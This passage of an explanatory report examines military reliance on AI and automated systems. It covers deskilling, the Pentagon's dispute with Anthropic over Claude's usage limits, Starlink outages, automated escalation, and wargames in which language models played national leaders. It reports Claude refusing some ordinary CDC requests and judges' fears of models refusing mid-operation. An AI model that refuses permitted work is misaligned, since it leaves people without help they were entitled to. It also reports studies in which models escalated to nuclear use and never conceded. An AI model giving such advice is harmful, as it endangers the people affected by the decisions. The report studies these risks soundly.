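A force that loses an algorithm loses the speed and scale it provided, and its people may no longer be able to do the work by hand. People get worse at tasks they stop practising, although the best measurements of this come from hospitals and airliners. A shortage of people may be harder to fix than lost skills, because a force can retrain the staff it has faster than it can replace those it has posted elsewhere. A force can also lose software that still works, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it ordered the removal of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic.

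### Crashes, attacks and withdrawals

Most technical failures are short, and everyone involved wants to fix them. During the Kabul evacuation, engineers repaired the airlift software within 12 hours. A crash is also easy to notice. A failure that leaves the screen working is worse, because users can mistake a map that has stopped updating for a map of a quiet front.

An enemy can jam a data link, break into a network or destroy the data centre that runs the software, and it can choose when to do so. A link that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. Most headquarters could tolerate this if it were spread evenly, at 14 minutes a day, but an enemy would rather cause all 88 hours of downtime in the first four days of a war.

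A supplier's withdrawal usually comes with more notice, but it may be permanent, and engineers have nothing to repair. The supplier can forbid a use in its contract, train a model to refuse it, stop providing new versions or, if it runs the service itself, switch it off. A government can also ban a company from selling abroad or ban its own forces from buying.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people are poor backups for machines. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants where operators watch an automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can change a setting in a few smooth moves. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot, correct too far the other way and set the whole process swinging. The operator then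 can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsiness is causing the swings.

Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. People learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators of the automated plants of her time were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which later operators would never acquire. The same may be happening in targeting. Officers who planned strikes by hand in 2003 are now senior or retired, and a lieutenant who joins a Maven unit today may never do so.

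Operators also need to know the current situation. In manually run plants, they might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the job is harder because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

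She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, the operators got good practice by switching to manual control at night whenever managers weren't present.

For some tasks, practice would not give crews a manual fallback. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. A Patriot crew could not learn to intercept ballistic missiles by hand either. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that leave only seconds to act. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. The fallback for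 a missile battery is therefore more likely to be a second battery than a better-trained crew.

### Polyps and cockpit maps

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) revisits her argument with case studies from three fields. Case studies can show that a problem persists but not how large it is.

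*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest measurements. It studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had started using software that marks possible polyps on the colonoscopy video. The researchers compared examinations the doctors still did without the software with examinations from the three months before it was introduced.

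Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without its help. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is uncertain. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and hurried doctors may have missed more. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had used more than 2,000 times. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the software to point things out, in which case a few weeks without it might restore their performance.

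Pilots seem to lose some skills much faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble recognising that an instrument had failed and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

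Image analysts do work quite similar to the Polish doctors', so a drop in their unaided performance would not be surprising, though it could be much larger or smaller than the doctors'. Targeting officers are more like the pilots, because Maven relieves them mainly of mental work, such as remembering which units are where, and the pilots had trouble with this kind of skill. But the analogy is loose, because a targeting cell shares its work among many people and a pilot has at most a small crew. An army could measure the loss directly by switching Maven off during an exercise and comparing the results with those of staff who had trained without it.

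### Back to the sextant

A force can recover a lost skill if it starts early enough. In 2006, the US Navy stopped training its officers to navigate by the stars because GPS was easier to use and accurate to within a few metres, compared with about a mile and a half for a navigator with a sextant. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. A sextant can't be jammed, and it is accurate enough for crossing an ocean, though not for aiming a missile.

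Celestial navigation was an easy skill to recover because the method had not changed, sextants were still available, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. One trained navigator can also do the whole job.

Manual targeting would be much harder to bring back. It depends on many offices knowing what to send one another, up-to-date procedures, and the older systems that Maven has been replacing.

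### Twenty people without their software

Suppose the 18th Airborne Corps lost Maven on the first day of a war. If its cell of roughly 20 people does work that took more than 2,000 in 2003, then without Maven, at the 2003 rate per person, it could do about 1% of that work. A list of 1,000 targets a day would shrink to ten. Even if the staffing comparison overstates the difference tenfold, the list would shrink to 100. The 2003 cell also had computers, so a cell with only paper and telephones would probably do worse.

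The corps would then need another 1,980 people. It could not borrow them from headquarters that had lost the same software at the same time, because those would be short of people too. Veterans of the 2003 cell could help, but a captain who was 28 when he served in it would now be 51.

Training new staff would take too long, even though the cell could grow quickly. If each of the 20 taught ten recruits in a three-month course, and all 220 then taught ten more each, the cell would have 220 people after three months and 2,420 after six. This assumes that the original 20 know the manual method and do nothing but teach. US forces made their 13,000 strikes on Iran in less than half the length of the first course.

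The commander would drop most of the targets. Ten targets a day might cover the missile launchers that most threaten the corps, but staff would have to rank the launchers themselves, which the software used to do. The commander might also accept more risk to the corps's soldiers, or delay the advance.

Losing one component would do far less damage. If the cell lost only its language model, staff would have to search documents and write summaries themselves, but they could still see the map and match weapons to targets. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a component of this kind.

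### Two uses and a deadline

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations.

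That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation normally used against companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also warned he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The court observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

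Anthropic refused, and on the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The war with Iran, in which US forces used Claude, began the next day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

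Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Label suspended on 26 March | Suspension refused on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Label struck down on 27 August | Label upheld 2–1 on 25 September |
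| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that limits built into Claude would stop it working |

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the San Francisco court, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They held that under the law before them, a supplier with good intentions could still be a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

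On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the Washington ruling does not ban the model from the rest of the government.

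### Could Anthropic have switched it off?

In the memorandum justifying the label, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The California court found undisputed evidence that it could not. A model running on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Only the contract forbade the two uses.

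The judges in Washington were worried about a different kind of failure, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model can refuse a request without any interference from its developer if it learned in training to refuse requests of that kind. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to fix this, and nobody claimed that the refusals had been deliberate. But a similar refusal could be harmful during a battle.

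A new version could also behave differently, because Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before soldiers use it, which should catch common refusals but could easily miss rare ones. Other companies' models have the same problem, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

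That concession also weakens an argument from the Washington case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the judges suggested in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier could justify the label. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with any language model, so only the lack of trust was specific to Anthropic.

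### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not companies, answer for how a war is fought, so a supplier should have no say in lawful uses of its product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) complains of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful uses. A company could also add restrictions after the force had come to depend on its product.

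Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is right, an officer with a few minutes to act might have to spend them waiting for the company to answer the phone. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its two limits, but an exception that requires a phone call would still be useless in most emergencies.

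Anthropic argues that a developer knows where its model fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A maker of artillery shells would be expected to warn an army not to fire them above a certain temperature, and few people would call that warning a veto.

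The comparison works well for autonomous weapons but less well for surveillance. Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. But it also objected that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Many people would agree, though an AI company has no special expertise in what the law should permit.

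The court said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. For a force worried about losing its software, a limit written into the contract is a fairly small problem, because planners can use something else for that task from the start. A limit that soldiers discover during an operation is much worse. Anthropic's two limits were written into the contract, so the Pentagon had a good reason to change suppliers but only a weak reason to call the company a threat.

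Changing suppliers did not remove such limits either. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts list one more restriction than Anthropic wanted. How OpenAI enforces the restrictions may matter more than their wording. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

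According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael later described Anthropic's terms more broadly, saying in a television interview on 20 November that they ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The court record mentions only the two disputed uses.

### Six months to remove a model

Among civilian agencies, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed more time, ordering on 5 March that Anthropic's products be removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

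Removal apparently took longer than that, since ETV Bharat reported in late September that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue" it. The delay may be partly legal, because the San Francisco court had suspended one of the two labels in March. In November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which doesn't rule out other work.

Contractors' trade associations told the California court of "workflows thrown into disarray" and said companies would have to re-engineer products with Claude's work built into them. But Palantir said that replacing Claude in Maven had not disrupted operations. The associations were arguing against the ban and Palantir was defending its product, so both had reasons to exaggerate. Both could also be right, if Palantir had designed Maven to work with different models and other companies had tied their products closely to one.

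Even a complete removal of Claude might leave some of its work in place. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the same court that one of the labels would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. That software would keep running after Claude was removed.

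The government also had trouble doing without Anthropic altogether. A supplier is much easier to give up when its competitors offer something just as good. In April, while the case was under way, news reports cited by the court said that the Pentagon's National Security Agency had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills.

### Starlink over Kherson

Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, is more dangerous. Starlink isn't a targeting algorithm, but Ukrainian units use it to transmit drone video and coordinate artillery. Software that searches this video for targets can't work if the video doesn't arrive.

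In July 2025, Reuters reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in autumn 2022. Soldiers lost their drone video, and artillery units that relied on the connection had trouble aiming. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it. That same month, a fault in SpaceX's software interrupted Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian drone commander said it was down along the entire front.

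SpaceX could cut Ukraine's service because it operates the network, but Anthropic could not reach the finished model it had given the Pentagon. The Pentagon also had months to move to other suppliers, while Ukraine had nothing else that could carry as much traffic to so many front-line units. SpaceX's control of the network and the lack of a substitute left Ukraine in a much worse position than any clause in Anthropic's terms of service could have left the Pentagon.

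### Spare models

The Pentagon has responded by using several suppliers, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. This approach protects well against a failure at one company. If two models are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both will be down for less than an hour a year, compared with 88 hours for one. If both run in a data centre that fails 0.5% of the time, the force will lose both for about 44 hours a year. Using several suppliers also protects less against refusals if they all object to the same uses.

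Each extra model needs testing too. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model for ten tasks and each supplier releases a new version every month. With one supplier, testers have 120 combinations of task and version to check in a year, and with three they have 360. They could cut this to 168 by testing the two spare models only on the two most urgent tasks. But if nobody has tested a spare model recently, staff may discover during an emergency that it formats coordinates differently or refuses a request that the main model accepted.

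A force that runs the software on its own computers can keep using it if a cable is cut or the supplier tries to switch it off. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven worth about $300 million. Its defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, and promised to "hold all the tools and all the keys in our hands". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this doesn't settle who updates the software, or what happens to Polish targeting if the contract ends.

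Those doubts are reasonable. The Pentagon had a copy of Claude that its developer could not shut down, and lost it anyway because of a political decision. A local copy also goes out of date without new versions. It would still be valuable to Poland in the first days of a war, when an enemy would be most likely to attack the country's links to the outside world.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that determine how the models behave, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. A developer cannot take back a copy that an army has downloaded, and the army can train the model to stop refusing military requests. But the enemy can download the same model and search for inputs that cause errors. The army also has to do the maintenance and security work that a supplier would otherwise do, and retraining to remove refusals may change other behaviour that testers had already checked.

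An open-weight model would make a good emergency backup for searching documents and drafting reports, where staff can check the results against the originals. A 20-person cell could use it to keep up with paperwork if the main model became unavailable, but not to locate the enemy's launchers if the drone video link had also failed.

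## What happens when the automated systems of opposing forces meet?

The automated systems of opposing forces can set each other off, and neither side can test beforehand how they will behave together. In theory, a chain of automatic responses could turn an accident into a battle within minutes. But the evidence comes mostly from wargames, and their results differ on how readily software escalates. The worst case would involve nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of those.

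### Four hundred untested pairs

Two opposing systems of 20 parts each contain 780 possible pairs of parts. Each side can test the 190 pairs inside its own system, but neither can test the 400 pairs made up of one part from each system. A force can simulate the enemy's system, but it has to guess at much of it, and the enemy may update its software the week before a war.

Scharre points out that a military system has an opponent who wants it to fail, whereas everyone who works on a nuclear power station wants it to run safely. An armed force therefore has good reason to hide how its software behaves. If a ship always fires at any drone within 3 km, an enemy who knows this can send cheap drones until the ship runs out of missiles. But if the rule stays secret, a neighbour with no hostile intent may fly a drone within that range without knowing the ship will fire.

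Two automated systems can also escalate when each follows a cautious rule. If each side's software sends 10% more drones than it detects, as a safety margin, a patrol of 100 drones draws a response of 110, and the first side then sends 121. If one side multiplies the number it detects by *a* and the other by *b*, each full round multiplies the numbers by *ab*, so they grow if *ab* is more than 1 and shrink if it is less. Here *ab* is 1.21, so the numbers double in about four rounds. If the second side instead sent 20% fewer drones than it detected, *ab* would be 0.88 and the numbers would shrink. Neither side can calculate *ab*, because each knows only its own factor. Testing either system against an opponent that never responds would show only a single 10% increase.

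### Five minutes off a coast

Suppose a Blue warship is patrolling 40 km off Red's coast, and both sides have switched on automatic modes because tension is high. A Red surveillance drone loses its satellite navigation and drifts towards the ship at 60 metres per second.

| Time | What happens | Who could stop the next step | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Blue's software marks the drone, 12 km away, as a possible attacker | Blue's watch officer | 150 seconds |
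| 2:30 | The drone comes within 3 km and the ship fires at it; Red's radar detects the launch but not the intended target | Red's duty officer | 10 seconds |
| 2:40 | Red's missile battery switches on its targeting radar | Blue's watch officer | 10 seconds |
| 2:50 | The ship jams that radar, which Red's software treats as the start of an attack | Red's duty officer | 10 seconds |
| 3:00 | The battery launches two missiles at the ship, at 300 metres per second | Blue's captain, who can still decide not to hit the battery in return | About 130 seconds |

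The best chance to stop the escalation is at the start, before anyone has fired, when Blue's officer has time to call Red by radio. After that, each officer has barely long enough to read an alert. Blue's captain has two minutes at the end, but by then missiles are on the way. Each side also knows only part of what happened. Blue doesn't know that the drone was lost, and Red doesn't know that Blue was firing at the drone.

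The example is dangerous because both sides have automated several responses in a row. The sequence depends on every one of them. If Red's battery needed an order to switch on its targeting radar, the sequence would pause after the first shot.

*Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how a machine could in effect start an armed conflict, either through autonomous vehicles provoking one another or through software responding automatically to a cyberattack. A cyber exchange might leave even less time to react, since nothing has to physically travel to a target, and it would also be harder to interpret. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country it attacked might struggle to tell this from a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style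 safeguards for AI risks*.

### The stock market's referee

Writers on military AI call this kind of runaway exchange a "flash war", a term that appears in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. They usually compare it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. American regulators concluded that an automated program had made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted, and prices collapsed.

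Scharre notes that other researchers dispute this account. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. If experts still disagreed about the cause of a stock market crash five years later, two hostile governments would probably find it much harder to agree on who started a naval battle.

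The comparison fails in one very important way, because no regulator can halt a war. After the crash, regulators expanded the use of "circuit breakers", which stop trading when a price falls too fast. On one day in August 2015 they stopped trading more than 1,000 times. CNAS (2021) warns that if machines take control of the fighting because people can't keep up, wars could become harder to end as well as to contain. An underwater drone that is out of contact when leaders agree a ceasefire might attack a ship hours later.

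War is also slower than trading in some respects. A program can sell shares in a fraction of a second, but missiles and ships take time to arrive, and a battery eventually runs out of missiles. That gives people some chances to intervene that traders did not have. But a sunk ship is a permanent loss, unlike a fall in share prices, which can reverse the same day.

### Wargames with people and with models

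*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, draws on a wargame in which the speed of automated systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, which is risky because the other side may not be able to see how much autonomy the systems have. RAND calls the study exploratory, and the wargame shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

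Later researchers had language models play national leaders rather than missile batteries, so the results are mainly evidence about the advice a model might give. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, including nuclear use in some cases. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in an imaginary US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

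In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, featured in 95% of the games. No model made a concession, even when losing.

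The simulation also had an accident rule, which occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one. Only that player knew it was an accident, much as only Red knew that its drone was lost. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases the accident rule had replaced the model's less extreme choice.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may not stay restrained in a crisis.

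### Two per cent or 95 per cent?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The study gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but the models chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

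The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the gap may be because Payne's games had an opponent that hit back and the benchmark did not.

Escalation may also come from the players' goals. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI models to simulate a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their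 models wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't say which difference mattered. But armed forces usually give their staff an objective, so the version with an assigned objective may be the closest to real use.

Instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. The result is encouraging, but they ran each version only ten times and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. An enemy's staff could just as easily write an instruction that made their own model more aggressive.

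The models were also inconsistent. In the benchmark, they gave the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asked only once could get unusually aggressive advice without knowing it.

None of these experiments connected the real weapons of two countries, and there is no real nuclear war to compare the results with. Running more games wouldn't fix this because, as League and Dawson explain, a thousand games with one model measure that model's biases very precisely, but not how a war would go. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

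### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and that the new system was probably wrong. He correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

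Petrov's decision shows that a person can use knowledge that a warning system lacks, in his case an idea of what a real attack would look like. But his reasoning would have failed if the false alarm had been larger. The American false warning in 1979 showed a major attack, so an officer who looked only at the number of missiles would have believed it. Engineers could also have programmed the Soviet system to treat warnings of very small attacks as doubtful, if they had thought of it beforehand.

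The case also does not show that having a person in the loop is enough. Soviet procedure required the duty officer to report the attack to his superiors, so an officer who followed it would have passed on the false alarm. Scharre says it is unclear what the superiors would have done. They could have telephoned Washington but would have had little reason to believe a denial, since a government that had just launched its missiles would also deny it.

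### Promises about nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The United States and China endorsed the principle together in November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. In November 2026, the two countries and Russia were seeking an agreement on it at a summit in Shenzhen, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a Russian account of a South China Morning Post report.

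These promises cover the decision to launch, but not the software that produces the warnings and options a leader sees. The promises are also hard to check, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not software. According to The Straits Times, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the same words for different amounts of automation.

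In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Michael Depp say that putting AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now, although work continues on areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more worrying account, reporting that the US military is adding AI to systems that try to predict a nuclear launch and find ways to prevent it. A prediction could give leaders more time than a warning that missiles are already in the air, but it could also tempt them to strike first in response to a launch that has only been predicted.

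### Could software slow a crisis down?

Good software might make a nuclear crisis safer. Suppose a leader has 12 minutes to respond to a warning, and staff need eight of them to check it. If software cut the check to two minutes, the leader would have ten minutes to think instead of four. Software could also compare satellite warnings with radar. In 1983, sunlight on clouds set off a false satellite warning that radar would not have confirmed. A leader who is confident that no attack is coming has less reason to launch one.

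James Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, argues that AI decision support would be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it would replace people's empathy, creativity and intuition. His claim seems too strong for a program that only compares readings from two sensors, but it is a fair worry about one that recommends how to respond.

One side's better information can also frighten the other. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, considers what would happen if AI made submarines easy to find. Countries hide nuclear missiles on submarines so that they can still retaliate after a surprise attack. A country that thought its rival could find its submarines might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis, even if the rival had no plan to attack.

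Leaders have an obvious reason not to let software launch nuclear weapons, since they would give up the most important decision they could ever make. According to a RAND paper summarised in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), AI-controlled doomsday machines are unlikely, and the greater worry is that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if an attack destroyed the leadership, could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking human operator.

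Giving an automated system control of a strike could make the threat more believable, because the leader could no longer back down. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian summary of their work. In their scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When an automated system controlled the strike, the public were over 13% more likely to believe Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence.

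The effect was moderate, and many participants did not change their minds. Still, the effect gives a government some reason to automate its nuclear threats, or to pretend that it has. A rival that cannot inspect the software would have to decide whether to believe the claim.

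## What can limit dependence and complexity, and what does it cost?

Armed forces can reduce the risks of automated systems, but they usually have to give up some speed, staff time or firepower. They give up the least with simple limits that crews can follow without new software. Software safeguards can also fail, and they give engineers more connections to check. The United States already has many suitable rules, but its auditors have found that it applies them unevenly.

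### Slowing down the targets that can wait

Software that passes a target straight from one stage to the next removes the pause in which somebody might question the target. Engineers can loosen this coupling by restoring the pause between some stages, without having to restore it between all of them.

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets for the first day of a war, of which 50 are mobile missile launchers and 950 are buildings. It approves the launchers as quickly as before, but an officer spends half an hour checking each building against a source the targeting software did not use. The checks take 475 hours, or an eight-hour shift for about 60 officers. Planners often know about such buildings years in advance, so staff could do much of the work in peacetime. Using a separate source matters more than spending half an hour, since staff reviewed the school building in Minab several times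 without correcting the database.

Modular design limits how far a fault spreads and makes parts easier to replace, but it can reduce accuracy. A detector that passes on only a label and a score discards details in the picture that might have helped the next module. Replaceable parts also need testing. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight suppliers of advanced AI models for its most secret networks, but Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not increased its capacity to evaluate the models to match.

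### Five seconds to decide

In *Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. ARI argues that people need at least a few seconds to judge the machine's choice rather than approve it automatically. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defensive systems that must react very quickly. ARI also wants human approval to be the norm, with full autonomy allowed only as an exception.

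The exemption for defensive systems makes military sense. In the earlier example of a missile 30 km from a base, a five-second wait would move the interception from 15 km to 12.5 km from the base. But Patriot would presumably be exempt, so the rule would not have protected either of the friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003.

Five seconds is also very little time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the Israeli officer who described checking Lavender's targets spent about 20 seconds on each. An operator might have time to stop an attack on an obvious ambulance, but would not have time to consult another source. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person placed at the end of the process can be "ornamental". She describes approaches that spread human control over a system's whole life, from research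 and testing to evaluation after use.

The rule would hinder a military most when an enemy jams the link to a weapon, because nobody could then approve the attack. Commanders could waive the rule in such cases, but it would achieve little if they did so routinely.

### A smaller search

A weapon that searches a smaller area for less time will encounter fewer things it could mistake for its target. Suppose a launcher drives off at 30 miles per hour. After five minutes it could be anywhere within about 20 square miles, and after ten minutes, anywhere within about 79. If there is one similar truck in every ten square miles, a weapon searching the whole area would encounter about two if the launcher had been driving for five minutes and eight if it had been driving for ten.

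Limiting the weapon's search to 20 square miles therefore does little to reduce the chance of finding the launcher if the force can get a weapon there within five minutes, but a slower force will often lose the launcher. Faster software earlier in the targeting cycle can shorten the delay, so that the weapon can search a smaller area and still find the launcher.

Commanders can also limit the type of target, for example by allowing a weapon to attack only radars that are transmitting, which few civilian vehicles resemble. The enemy can then protect its radars by switching them off, although it cannot use them while they are off.

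Some limits add almost no complexity. A weapon with fuel for ten minutes has a time limit that no software fault can remove. A geographic boundary adds more complexity because the weapon has to determine its position, usually from satellite signals that an enemy can jam. Designers then have to decide what the weapon should do if it loses its position, and testers have to check that it does so.

### Before the contract and after it

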